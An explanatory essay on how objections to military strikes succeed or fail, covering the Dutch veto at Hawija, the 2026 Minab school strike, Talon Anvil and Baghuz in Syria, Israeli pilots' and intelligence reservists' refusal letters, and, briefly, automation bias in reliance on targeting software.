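Denmark's practice suggests that information affected how countries used their vetoes. From the start, Denmark sent a lawyer and an intelligence officer to Qatar along with its card holder. The head of a Danish air warfare center told the commission that the Danes usually refused missions because their intelligence officer thought the evidence was too poor. The Dutch had neither specialist there when they accepted the target at Hawija. They had decided in May 2015 to move their lawyer from Jordan to Qatar, but he arrived at the end of June, after the strike.

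### The strike on Hawija

Hawija is a town in northern Iraq that IS held from 2014 to 2017. IS was making car and truck bombs in a group of warehouses in the town's industrial area. Three residential neighborhoods formed a half circle around the warehouses. American planners first proposed five 500-pound bombs, but that plan exceeded the coalition's limit of zero expected civilian deaths. They switched to one 500-pound bomb and five lighter precision weapons called Small Diameter Bombs. The new estimate was that a daytime strike would kill one person, a guard, and a night strike would kill no one.

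Only the United States and the Netherlands had the lighter bombs. American aircraft were probably using theirs in Syria, so the coalition asked the Dutch.

The first plan set the attack for 21:00 on 2 June 2015. The two Dutch card holders rejected that time because people go outside in the evening to cool off. One of them also recalled a mosque in the area and worried about worshippers walking home past the warehouses. The American planner resisted because a later attack would mean rescheduling a refueling aircraft, but he gave way and moved the attack to about midnight.

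Two F-16s released their bombs two minutes after midnight, from 8 to 16 kilometers away. The 500-pound bomb failed to explode. The first of the lighter bombs hit, and the explosives in the factory went off in an enormous secondary explosion. According to the Sorgdrager commission, daytime video shows that the blast destroyed the industrial zone and part of the nearest neighborhood. PAX, a Dutch peace organization that has interviewed survivors, counts at least 85 civilian deaths.

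The estimate of zero deaths had not included such an explosion. The coalition's method calculated only the effects of the bombs it dropped and left the commander to consider what they might set off. The Dutch defense minister told parliament in 2020 that experts had assessed this risk separately, but the Sorgdrager commission found no trace of that assessment. The two card holders thought they might be the experts the minister meant, but said they had not made such an assessment.

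### What the card holders could know

| Information | Who had it | Did the Dutch card holders have it? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA note on possible damage because of the adjacent residential neighborhood | The United States and its closest intelligence partners | No |
| A mosque in the area | Not a secret | Yes, at least one of them |
| Six detections of homemade explosives | The coalition's targeting board | Yes, in the target package |
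| The amount of explosives | Nobody before the strike, as far as the inquiry could find | No |
| Displaced people living in the industrial zone | Local residents | Apparently not |

Critics in the press described the CIA's note as a warning that the Americans had kept from the Dutch. The Sorgdrager commission rejected the idea that it was deliberately withheld, because many partners could not see such material under the usual secrecy rules. The CIA had also accepted the target, and the planners may already have taken the note into account when they chose lighter bombs. A Dutch officer who read the note might have concluded that the Americans had dealt with the problem.

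Other gaps had little to do with secrecy, since anyone could have asked what would happen if a bomb factory blew up with its stock inside. Earlier strikes on such sites had caused only limited secondary explosions, and the Dutch had not analyzed them systematically. American officials told the commission that Hawija was an outlier and that they had no information suggesting such a large blast.

The commission also thought a well-prepared detachment should have known that people lived as well as worked in the industrial zone. Moving the attack to midnight reduced the risk to people walking home from the mosque, but not to displaced people who slept in the workshops.

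The commander in Jordan left the assessment to his delegates and relied on American information. He told the commission that the Netherlands would carry out an attack if the Americans considered the target good enough. It is unclear who represented the Dutch when a coalition working group discussed Hawija on 28 May. The liaison officer and the two card holders each named somebody else.

The commission's main finding was that the Dutch had too little intelligence and knowingly took risks. It also found that ministers had overstated the safeguards to parliament. According to Dutch News' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025), Jeanine Hennis, the defense minister at the time of the strike, misled members by saying that the pilot could have aborted the mission. A later minister wrote in 2019 that the card holder could have called off the attack at any time because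 he was watching it live, and parliament also heard that the card holder had consulted a lawyer. In fact, no lawyer took part, and the pilots could not see people on the ground from that distance at night. A card holder also would not normally intervene once a planned mission was under way.

In July 2020 the Dutch armed forces revised their instructions, telling card holders more explicitly to ask for intelligence about such risks. The government apologized in March 2025 for the suffering and for misinforming parliament, as PAX's *Dutch apologies are an important step for Hawija residents* describes. The Netherlands Ministry of Defence (2026) ordered an inquiry into the detachment commander's conduct.

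### Does a veto survive hierarchy better than advice?

The argument over the hour of the attack is good evidence that a national veto can give an objection force. Lieutenant General James Terry, the American commander of the campaign, wanted to hit the factory as soon as possible. Two Dutch pilots got the attack moved by about three hours despite the planner's resistance, because the coalition could not use their aircraft without their consent. In Uruzgan, an American lawyer with a sound objection had no such leverage. The Dutch officers also answered to The Hague rather than to Terry, so they needed less courage to say no than an American would have.

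But card holders answer to their own superiors, and their government wants to be a useful ally. The Netherlands' deputy chief of defense told the Sorgdrager commission that the country had ranked third or fourth in the coalition by number of missions, which he attributed to its reputation and its weapons. A country that often refused targets could lose that standing. After the Dutch began using the lighter bombs in May 2015, their attacks in built-up areas rose from about 24 a month to about 67. Targets in these areas most needed checking, but the Dutch card holders in Qatar still had no intelligence specialist to check them.

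A veto also protects civilians only if the government holding it wants to use it for that purpose. Iraq had to approve the strike too. Jumaa Inad, who endorsed it as a regional commander and later became defense minister, told the commission that he would have endorsed it even if he had foreseen the result, because the target was so important.

A veto's other weakness is that another country may carry out the refused strike. In the earlier calculation, ordinary advice stopped 33 percent of wrong strikes and halt authority stopped 51 percent. A veto would also stop 51 percent if no other country flew the strikes the card holder refused. If others flew half of them, it would stop only 26 percent. The veto does better than advice only if others take over fewer than about 36 percent of the refused targets. If poor access to intelligence also halved the card holder's chance of noticing an error,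 the 26 percent would fall to 13.

Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, reported in 2020 that another ally had refused the Hawija strike before the Dutch accepted it. The commission found this implausible because only the United States, besides the Netherlands, had the lighter bombs. A Dutch refusal might have delayed the attack until American aircraft were free. The delay could have given analysts time to learn more about the factory, or the same explosion could have happened a week later.

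The reason for a refusal determines whether it should concern the rest of the coalition. A country that declines a target because its own rules are stricter has not shown that anything is wrong with the target. But if a Danish intelligence officer finds the evidence too weak, that objection still applies when an American flies the mission. A coalition could require its planners to answer such objections before they offer the target to another air force.

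## Objections that were recorded and did not change the outcome

A coalition partner can withhold its aircraft, but an analyst, drone pilot or lawyer within a single force can often only record a doubt and hope that the right person reads it before the strike. The record may never reach the people choosing the target, or it may reach a commander who waives it. Sometimes nobody objects until after the strike, when an objection can affect only what happens next. American forces have had cases of each kind, at Minab in Iran and in the campaign against Islamic State in Syria.

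### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. American forces were attacking a Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. Straight Arrow News describes satellite pictures that show the school and the base as one compound in 2013. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. A 2018 picture shows brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch.

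Reported death tolls range from just over 150 to 182. The Minab prosecutor counted 156 dead. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) gives the same total, made up of 120 pupils, 26 school staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. A UN fact-finding mission also cited the prosecutor's figures, according to Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công*. Iranian state media had reported 168 children and 14 adults dead. But Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* gives 168 as the total death toll, so some outlets may have mistaken an early total for a count of children.

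Most of what the public knows about the American decision comes from anonymous officials. Some of them told The New York Times (2026) in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. They said officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

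Much less is on the record. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, linked the damage to an American attack in testimony to the House of Representatives in May, ABC Color reports, but the US government has not formally accepted responsibility. In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to attribute the strike to the United States and said the country had not done everything feasible to verify the target. That finding concerns what the United States failed to do, while the claims about who ignored which warning still rest on anonymous sources.

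### The analyst's note

In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to a June Bloomberg report cited by the Los Angeles Times. The database continued to list the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says nobody ever saw the analyst's entry. In CNN's account, as summarized by Aydogan (2026) in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, a separate surveillance tool detected the changes, but the finding did not reach the main database or the decision-makers.

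If these accounts are right, no objection reached the people who built the strike list. The analyst had noticed the error and recorded it in writing, and a more assertive analyst might have achieved no more. In 2019 there may have been no proposal to strike the site, and therefore no commander to warn. A two-challenge rule cannot help someone who does not know about the decision, which may be made years later by people who are not yet in their posts.

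The analyst may not have thought of the note as an objection, since recording that a fence has gone up is different from arguing that a building should come off a target list. Kaine (2026), a letter from a US senator to the defense secretary, describes the intelligence more strongly, as a warning that the school should be removed from the list. If that is accurate, somebody may have received a recommendation and failed to act on it, which would be a different failure from a missing connection between two systems.

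### The waived warnings

The warnings that did reach senior officers came from the Pentagon's two target databases, the older MIDB and MARS, the system designed to replace it. Both flagged some Iranian records as out of date and in need of review. A senior officer had to approve adding such a site to the strike list, according to Sofokleous10's *CNN* (2026), a Greek account of CNN's reporting. This resembles halt authority, because the process stops by default until someone senior restarts it.

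Three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved some strikes, including the one at Minab. Two of the three gave "expediency" as the reason. According to a summary of the CNN report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers for targets in the last days before the war and for weeks afterwards. Analysts updated mobile and higher-threat targets first and had not checked many fixed sites when the war began.

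There is some justification for that order of work. A missile launcher can kill American troops within hours, while a site listed in an old record as a naval base is usually still one. A warning attached to many records also gives a commander little reason to worry about any particular one.

But a fixed site can usually wait. With the invented values used earlier for halting a strike, about a 1 percent chance of error justified a pause before attacking a building, and the chance of error in a ten-year-old record could easily be that high. Checking might not have taken long either. If, again with invented numbers, 400 of the first day's 1,000 targets had stale records and comparing each with a recent satellite picture took 20 minutes, the job would take about 133 hours, or one twelve-hour shift for 11 analysts. The true workload may have been far greater, and Central Command wanted to paralyze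 Iran's forces before they could respond, so leaving hundreds of sites off the first day's list would have made that harder. Commanders could still have postponed the unchecked sites and struck the others.

It is unclear whether an officer looked at the Minab record individually or approved it as part of a batch. Senior approval only works as a safeguard if the senior officer considers each case, and an officer who signs for several hundred records at once has not decided that any of them is sound.

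The analyst's note and the database warnings would have been much more useful together. The commanders did not receive the note, which was specific to the site. They did receive the warnings, but these did not indicate that the naval base was partly a school. Israel's two warnings of September 2023 had the same weakness.

### The missing civilian-harm review

A third check did not take place. After the 2021 Kabul strike, the Pentagon built up teams to reduce harm to civilians. Around 200 people once did this work, according to ProPublica reporting cited by Straight Arrow News. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut several of the teams by roughly 90 percent, leaving fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, although the command later refilled a few posts for the Iran campaign.

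Officials told the Los Angeles Times that no member of the team reviewed the Minab site. They blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the group out of planning and operations. Restoring the ten posts would have addressed only the cuts. The rules did not require such a review, though it had become routine in recent years.

It is unclear whether a review would have saved the school, and the officials themselves were unsure. Ten people facing 1,000 targets would have had to choose which to examine, and a compound listed as a naval base might not have stood out. But their work included mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, which required looking beyond the target folder. The school operated openly, so someone with a current map of Minab's schools might have caught the error. Some staff had expected the Maven targeting software to flag outdated data.

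### The unpublished report

Objecting after the strike has also been difficult. The first two stages of the damage assessment, which indicated American responsibility, were complete within a week, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources said Central Command had also restricted access to interviews with those involved, though the interviews could have helped officers who were still choosing targets in Iran.

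A US official gave CNN a more innocent explanation, that the Pentagon had intended its separate investigation to replace the third stage because the case needed people from outside the agencies involved. One of Cohen's sources replied that both could have gone ahead at the same time. In any case, DIA analysts may hesitate to volunteer unwelcome findings. In 2025 the agency's third-stage assessment of American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted President Trump's claim that they had destroyed Iran's nuclear capabilities, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job.

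The investigating officer submitted his findings to Central Command in April. The official told CNN that the delay since then was due to the need to examine failures going back years. In October, however, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. In a transcript posted by Rupar (2026), Hegseth said on 20 October that the investigation was continuing and that the Pentagon would release it "when it's time".

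Congress has had little success in forcing the Pentagon to release its report. In June, senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until he submitted it (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). A provision in the House defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to a committee within 30 days of completing it, but the Pentagon could postpone that deadline by continuing to call the investigation unfinished. Democrats won control of Congress in November and promised to investigate Hegseth's handling of the Pentagon (CNA, *Hegseth vows to keep fighting from Pentagon, defends Iran war*, 2026). They take over in January 2027. At the start of December 2026, the Pentagon had still not published its findings.

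### Talon Anvil

Objectors in Syria spoke repeatedly to the people running the strikes, whereas the analyst who noticed the changes at Minab never did. Talon Anvil, a secret American strike cell that at times had fewer than 20 people, directed much of the bombing of Islamic State between 2014 and 2019. Dave Philipps, Eric Schmitt and Mark Mazzetti of the New York Times described it in *Civilian Deaths Mounted as Secret Unit Pounded ISIS* (2021), based largely on interviews with current and former officials.

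Sources said the cell had repeatedly killed people who had no part in the fighting, including farmers and fleeing families. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm who had seen the military's classified data, said the rate of civilian casualties was ten times that of similar operations he had tracked in Afghanistan.

Air Force intelligence teams argued with the Talon Anvil cell over a secure telephone line. CIA officers complained to special operations leaders. Some pilots refused to bomb doubtful targets in crowded areas, and some of the cell's own members declined to take part in strikes on people who did not seem to be fighters. Former officials said they also reported their concerns to their immediate superiors and to the command overseeing the air war, and that their superiors ignored them. One former intelligence officer recalled watching women and children stumble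 out of a bombed building in Karama in 2017. He reported the casualties and heard nothing back. The cell would strike again within hours or days, so a superior who took his report seriously could have tightened the rules for the next target.

Most of these sources are anonymous, and they may remember the strikes they opposed better than those that went well. The cell was also fighting an enemy that hid among civilians, and its local allies were taking heavy losses. But the objections came from people in several organizations, including some who dropped the bombs and some who worked inside the cell, so they are hard to attribute to one disgruntled office.

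The complaints had little effect partly because the people who wanted a strike could also decide how much review it received. A strike classified as self-defense needed fewer checks than a planned one, and the rules allowed the cell to claim self-defense on behalf of allied Syrian fighters. An Air Force officer who reviewed the strikes told the newspaper that by the end of 2018 the task force behind the cell was claiming self-defense for about 80 percent of them.

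### Baghuz

On 18 March 2019, during the last battle for Islamic State's territory, an American F-15E dropped a 500-pound bomb on a crowd beside a river at Baghuz, in eastern Syria, then dropped 2,000-pound bombs as survivors sought cover. Staff at the air operations center in Qatar were watching drone video and had not expected the attack. One analyst typed "We just dropped on 50 women and children" into a secure chat, according to Philipps and Schmitt's *How the U.S. Hid an Airstrike That Killed Dozens of Civilians in Syria* (2021).

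Task Force 9, the secretive special operations force that included Talon Anvil, had called in the strike as self-defense. The staff in Qatar could not object beforehand because they did not know about it.

Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, an Air Force lawyer at the center, quickly ordered the crews to preserve their video, told his superiors that the strike might be a war crime, and reported it to the Air Force's criminal investigators. One of them told him that the investigators would probably not look into it, because they usually examined civilian deaths only when they expected publicity or a local outcry. Korsak then went to the Pentagon's inspector general. Gene Tate, an evaluator in that office, worked on the case but said that his superiors stalled the report and removed all mention of the strike. Tate lost his position in 2020 after criticizing the office's leaders. Korsak wrote to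 the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2021.

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a new review only after the newspaper published the story. Army General Michael Garrett led it, and the Pentagon released a short summary in May 2022. Garrett disputed important parts of the account. He found no violation of the law of war and no evidence that anyone had acted to conceal what happened. He attributed 56 deaths to the strike, compared with about 70 in an early assessment, and classified 52 of the dead as fighters, including one child. He concluded that the ground commander had believed no civilians were present, based on information that turned out to be inaccurate.

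Garrett faulted the military for late reporting and for not following its own procedures after the strike. His findings therefore support Korsak on the need for a proper inquiry, but Garrett rejected the suspicion of a crime. The full review is classified, so outsiders cannot check how he decided which of the dead were fighters.

### Where the objections were lost

| Objection | When | Who received it | Result |
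|---|---|---|---|
| Changes at the Minab site (analyst) | Years before the strike | Apparently nobody who was choosing targets | Never delivered |
| Outdated records (target databases) | Before the strike | Senior commanders | Waived for speed, according to unnamed sources |
| Doubts about Talon Anvil's targets (analysts, aircrew) | Before and after strikes | The cell, superiors and the air command | Some crews refused, but the pattern continued |
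| Possible war crime at Baghuz (lawyer) | After the strike | Superiors, investigators and the inspector general | New review only after press coverage |

Connecting the two systems might have saved the school at Minab, but it would not have helped with Talon Anvil, where the critics could already telephone the cell. The remedy for waived warnings is to limit who may waive them and for how many targets at a time. An earlier warning at Baghuz would have required the task force to tell the operations center what it was about to do.

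### Objections that stopped a strike

The known cases make dissent look less effective than it is. Journalists and investigators look into a strike because people died. When an analyst's objection stops a strike, there are no deaths to investigate and seldom a reason to declassify anything.

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose people object to 100 wrong strikes and stop 60 of them, and the public learns of 1 percent of the stopped strikes and 25 percent of the 40 that went ahead. On average, the public would hear of 0.6 successful objections and 10 failed ones, so objections would appear to work about 6 percent of the time rather than 60 percent. Central Command had hit 5,500 targets in Iran by 11 March 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It has not published how many target nominations its staff rejected.

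Some recorded objections did succeed. In 1945 Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, removed Kyoto from the atomic bomb target list because of its cultural importance, although the general running the bomb project kept trying to restore it. Stimson could do this because he was a cabinet member with direct access to the president. His objection saved Kyoto but exposed Nagasaki, which took its place on the list. The pilots who refused Talon Anvil's requests are a better example of successful dissent by people lower in the hierarchy, and the public knows of them only because reporters were investigating the cell's failures.

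Armed forces also choose which successes to publicize. The Israeli military has released recordings from Gaza in which crews call off strikes after noticing children. The recordings show that crews sometimes do this, but not how often. Other claims are too weak to count as evidence. Randy Manner, a retired American general, said on television that Central Command was refusing to strike civilian targets in Iran, but admitted he had no firsthand knowledge, according to MEAWW's *CENTCOM ‘already saying no’ to Pentagon on Iran civilian targets*.

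The public record also omits failures, including errors that people noticed but did not report and wrong strikes that nobody investigated. The known cases can therefore show how an objection gets lost, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens. A force could find out by logging every objection and its result. Even then, it would often not learn whether the objector was right, because after calling off a strike it may never discover who was in the building.

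## Collective refusal by Israeli pilots and intelligence reservists

Some pilots refused individual missions, out of public view, when Talon Anvil asked them to bomb doubtful targets. In Israel, groups of pilots and intelligence soldiers have announced in open letters that they would refuse a whole category of missions. Many were reservists, civilians who serve for part of each year. The Israeli air force depends on them even in wartime, which gives them leverage that the army does not want them to use.

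Unlike a dissenter, a pilot who refuses a mission need not argue against it, and he may say nothing to whoever flies it instead.

### When a soldier must refuse

In October 1956 the Israeli Border Police imposed an unusually early curfew on Arab villages inside Israel, and a battalion commander ordered his men to kill anyone who broke it. Villagers from Kafr Qasim, who had not heard about the curfew, were walking home from their fields when the police shot them. Al-Monitor (2016) puts the number of dead at 49, while *Missing in Action* (Bassok, 2016) puts it at 43.

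The trial that followed established the doctrine of the "manifestly unlawful order" in Israeli military law, according to *Black Flag at a Crossroads* (2013). Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that the illegality must fly over such an order like a black flag. A defect that only a lawyer would notice is not enough. A soldier who obeys an order that later turns out to be illegal normally has a defense in court, but if the illegality was manifest, he has no defense because he had a duty to disobey.

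Some officers disobeyed that day. Captain Levi, who commanded a company in another village, told the court that the order had seemed "OK and logical" in the briefing room but became hard to carry out once he saw the people. A sergeant let a boy with his sheep and an old man with a wagon go home. One of the judges thought the other villages had escaped a massacre because they had better roads and more obedient residents, rather than because the police had acted on their consciences.

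Bassok concludes that seeing the victims helps soldiers recognize an atrocity, and that aircrews, who attack from a distance after lawyers have cleared the target, seldom get that chance.

The law treats other refusals differently:

| What a pilot does | Kind of objection | Position in Israeli law |
|---|---|---|
| Argues against a strike, then flies it | Dissent | Compatible with obeying orders |
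| Will not fight in any war | Full conscientious objection | The defense minister may grant an exemption |
| Will serve, but not in the occupied territories | Selective refusal | No exemption, and possible detention |
| Will not carry out an order to shoot families walking home | Disobeying a manifestly unlawful order | A duty |

In *Zonstien v. Judge-Advocate General* (2002), eight reservists challenged the rule on selective refusal before the Supreme Court of Israel. They had received 28 to 35 days' detention for refusing to serve in the occupied territories. One compared his service there to giving a religious person non-kosher food. The court presumed they were sincere but upheld the minister's decision not to exempt them. It reasoned that selective objectors would be more numerous than pacifists and hard to distinguish from people who only opposed government policy. It added that if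 soldiers could refuse to serve in the West Bank, others could refuse to remove settlements.

Most democracies that exempted pacifists did not exempt selective objectors, who refuse some military service but not all, though the Netherlands and Australia did. The reservists had dropped their claim that the army's activities in the territories were illegal, so the judgment did not settle when a pilot could refuse a particular strike.

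### The bomb that killed Salah Shehadeh

On 22 July 2002 an Israeli aircraft dropped a one-ton bomb on a house in Gaza City where Salah Shehadeh, the head of Hamas's operational branch, was staying. The bomb killed Shehadeh, his wife, his 15-year-old daughter and another Hamas member. It also killed 13 civilians, most of them in a garage and huts next door.

A commission of inquiry reported on the strike in 2011, and the Israel Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its findings in *Salah Shehadeh-Special Investigatory Commission*. Commanders had twice called off the operation because Shehadeh's daughter was in the house. But the security service had only a few days to find out who was in the neighboring buildings, after a much longer effort to find Shehadeh.

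Several officials expressed objections or doubts about the plan, the most senior being the deputy head of that service and the army's deputy chief of staff. The commission commended these two men for voicing their concerns and for then accepting their superiors' decision. The strike went ahead even though few objectors in any army have more access than they had.

### An officer who withheld the time of attack

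Less than six months later, a junior intelligence officer did stop a strike. On 7 January 2003, after an attack in Tel Aviv had killed 23 people, two helicopters were ready for a retaliatory strike. The officer was supposed to tell the crews when people were entering a particular building. According to Bassok, who relies on Israeli press reports, the army stated in the order that it had chosen this method to cause as many casualties as possible.

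The officer warned his commanders that innocent people might die and said the order was manifestly illegal. He ignored a direct command to send the information, and the army cancelled the operation. It then moved him to an administrative post, and the chief of staff reprimanded the head of his signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, over the failure to pass on the information.

The unit's head told his soldiers that none of them could refuse an order as illegal, because military intelligence was not directly involved in hurting Palestinians. He said that if anyone could decide not to attack, it was pilots and other combatants. This is a poor division of responsibility, because the person who reports who is entering a building may know more about those people than the pilot does.

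The officer's refusal worked because the helicopter crews needed information that he controlled. He had not seen any victims, so reasoning about an order can sometimes lead someone to refuse it, as Bassok expects seeing victims to do.

### The pilots' letter of 2003

That September, pilots did claim the right to decide. Scoop's *Israeli Air Force Pilots Refuse to Attack* reproduces their letter to the air force commander, Dan Halutz. The signers opposed "attack orders that are illegal and immoral" in the occupied territories and refused to take part in air attacks on civilian population centers. They promised to keep flying every mission in defense of Israel. Scoop counted 25 signers, while McGreal's (2003) *Israeli pilots’ revolt ruffles feathers* gives the more usual figure of 27. The best known was Brigadier General Yiftah Spector, who had taken part in the bombing of Iraq's nuclear reactor.

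The letter came 14 months after the Shehadeh strike but did not mention it. JTA took the letter to refer to targeted killings, Israel's strikes on individual militants. The pilots did not say how many nearby civilians would make them refuse a strike, or whether they would attack a militant on an empty road.

Halutz objected that nobody could refuse in advance "an order that was not yet given". The chief of staff, Moshe Ya'alon, called the letter a set of political statements "dressed up in military uniforms" and compared the signers to a soldier the army had jailed for refusing to remove an illegal settlement outpost, according to Al Bawaba's *Israeli Air Force pilots express refusal to carry out missions* (2003). The air force dismissed the signers.

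Halutz was right that the black flag test applies to a particular order, and the letter covered a whole category. But a pilot may never learn enough about an order to apply the test. A reserve captain quoted by Bassok said that a pilot "does not know anything" beyond the order itself. A pilot who expects to lack that information has a reason to decide beforehand which missions he will fly.

### The Unit 8200 letter of 2014

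On 12 September 2014, 43 veterans and reservists of Unit 8200 published a letter to the prime minister and their commanders, refusing "to take part in actions against Palestinians" (Institute for Palestine Studies, *Open letter to Prime Minister Netanyahu*, 2014). Greenberg's *Israel Intelligence Reservists Say They’ll No Longer Spy On Palestinians* reported that only 27 of them were still reservists and could therefore refuse service.

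Their main complaint was surveillance. They wrote that the unit spied on Palestinians, including those not involved in violence, and that Israel used the information for political persecution and to recruit collaborators. They also objected that defendants in military courts could not see the intelligence against them. The letter did not mention airstrikes, although DW's *Israeli elite unit soldiers condemn army abuses* includes targeted killings among the activities they were protesting.

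The head of the signers' unit had told his soldiers in 2003 that intelligence work keeps people at a distance from the harm. The signers rejected this idea. One of them said in Ynetnews' *Intel troops* that each person passes on information and "everyone shirks responsibility". The army's spokesman called the letter an "exploitation of military service" for political ends and promised serious disciplinary action, according to JTA's *IDF, fellow reservists condemn refusal letter* (2014).

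### Letters about the Gaza war in 2025

In April 2025 about 950 reserve and former members of the air force demanded the return of the hostages held in Gaza, even if that required an immediate end to the fighting. They wrote that the war served "primarily political and personal interests", according to Ynetnews' *Air Force reservists who signed letter against continuing war to be removed*. They warned that continuing the war would kill hostages, soldiers and innocent civilians. Their demand concerned the war as a whole, not the choice of targets.

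The signers also did not refuse to serve, and they stressed that the letter was "not a call for refusal", according to Jones (2025) in *Air Force Retirees and Reservists Dismissed From Service After Publishing Political Statement*. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu replied that "refusal is refusal", even in euphemistic language (Dawn, 2025). The air force decided to dismiss the signers who were still active reservists, about one in ten of the total according to i24NEWS's *IDF kicks out reservist pilots who signed letter threatening to shirk duty*. Halutz, who had condemned the pilots in 2003, signed this letter, according to TRT World's *Netanyahu furious as Israeli Air Force's 1,000 reservists demand end*.

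An actual refusal followed in June, when 41 soldiers from intelligence and cyber units declared that they would not take part in "Netanyahu's survival war", according to TRT World's *41 Israeli army personnel renounce military service*. Some promised to refuse openly and others to find quieter ways. They too objected to the political purpose of the offensive. By September, a group called Soldiers for Hostages claimed more than 360 refusers. The refusals had not disrupted operations, and only a handful had led to prison, according to TRT World's *Israeli troops involved in Gaza genocide, their mothers resist redeployment*.

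Fifteen of the suspended air force officers took their case to the High Court. The air force then agreed to let them return to reserve duty because the fighting had eased, Israel National News reported that December.

*Hundreds of IDF reservists urge IDF chief to 'root out Jewish terrorism'* (Ganot, 2026) reports that hundreds of reservists petitioned the chief of staff in August 2026 to act against settler violence in the West Bank. This was a petition rather than a refusal.

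### Political leverage or a last resort?

The army argues that if pilots can withhold their service until the government changes course, a few hundred people with rare skills gain a power over policy that other voters lack. Soldiers with opposing politics could use the same power to prevent the removal of a settlement. In Ynetnews' *Air Force reserve officers who called for an end to war*, the air force adds that the 2025 signers used their identity as aircrew to imply that the army was fighting for political reasons. It says this threatened unit cohesion and public trust while the air force was preparing to attack Iran.

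This is a strong argument against refusing to serve until a war ends, but a weaker one against refusing to drop a one-ton bomb in a crowded neighborhood. The law already limits how a government may fight, and a pilot who respects those limits isn't making policy. The pilots combined the two kinds of objection in their 2003 letter. They refused to harm civilians but also blamed the occupation for corrupting Israeli society, which made it easier for Ya'alon to call the refusal political.

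Defenders of the signers say that internal routes had failed. The 2003 and 2014 letters do not establish this, because neither describes a complaint that the signers had first made to their superiors. Other people's experiences are better evidence. Two deputy chiefs could not change the plan to kill Shehadeh, and the intelligence officer who warned his commanders in January 2003 received a direct order to proceed. The control department was not an alternative, since it reviews intelligence assessments rather than missions.

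The air force suspended the 15 officers in the 2025 case for signing a letter in which they criticized but did not refuse to serve. They said that they were given no hearing and that their appeals against the suspension went unanswered for months. If the air force punishes criticism as severely as refusal, a reservist has less reason to stop at criticism. He may also prefer to say nothing and find an excuse not to fly.

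### Did refusal change targeting?

Participants say the movement included more people than those who signed. The 2003 signers said that dozens of other pilots were already avoiding targeted killings through private arrangements with their squadron commanders. In a speech posted on the Marxists Internet Archive, one signer said that the organizers spoke to more than a hundred pilots, many of whom supported the idea but were afraid to sign. Nobody outside the group has confirmed either claim. Attack helicopters carried out almost all the targeted killings, and only two attack helicopter pilots signed.

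The documented changes have explanations other than the pilots' letter. The 2011 commission found that the harm to civilians in the Shehadeh strike was disproportionate in hindsight, blamed an intelligence failure, and ruled out any crime. It reported that Israel had since carried out fewer targeted killings and changed its procedures. It credited new technology, internal investigations that began soon after the strike, and above all a December 2006 Supreme Court ruling on when such killings are lawful. The official summary does not mention the pilots, and the investigations can't have been a response to their letter, which was written 14 months after the strike. The pilots may still have influenced the public debate, and officials who considered the letter illegitimate had little reason to give them credit.

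Supporters of refusal had a clearer effect through the courts. According to Al Mezan (2011), the commission resulted from a High Court petition by the activist Yoav Hass and Yesh Gvul, a group that supports soldiers who refuse. Yesh Gvul then dismissed the commission's report as a whitewash (Friedman, *'Deaths in 2002 Shehadeh killing came from faulty intel'*).

The commission recommended keeping a transcript of every decision-making discussion about a targeted killing, and telling ministers when senior officials have substantial reservations. These measures would help a dissenting senior official such as the deputy chief of staff, but not a pilot or a junior intelligence officer.

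Refusal can also remove the people most likely to stop a bad strike. Suppose five pilots in a squadron of 20 would break off an attack if they saw a child. If the commander assigns pilots at random, the pilot would turn back in 25 percent of such attacks. If three of those five sign a refusal letter and the air force dismisses them, two of the remaining 17 would turn back, or about 12 percent. The signers would avoid taking part themselves, but a child near the target would be in more danger than before, unless the letter persuaded commanders to order fewer such attacks.

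## The cost of disagreeing with a machine's recommendation

An analyst who doubts a target nomination from software can override it, if authorized to do so, without signing a protest letter or leaving the service. But the analyst may later have to explain the decision, and disagreeing with the system can be harder to defend than following it.

### Automation bias and justified reliance

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its reliability warrants. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to follow one's own judgment over an algorithm's advice despite evidence that the algorithm is better.

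Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that over-reliance can cause errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, or errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. Organizations can encourage both. In 2003, US Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, partly because the system's automated tracking and identification failed. Horowitz and Kahn also blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

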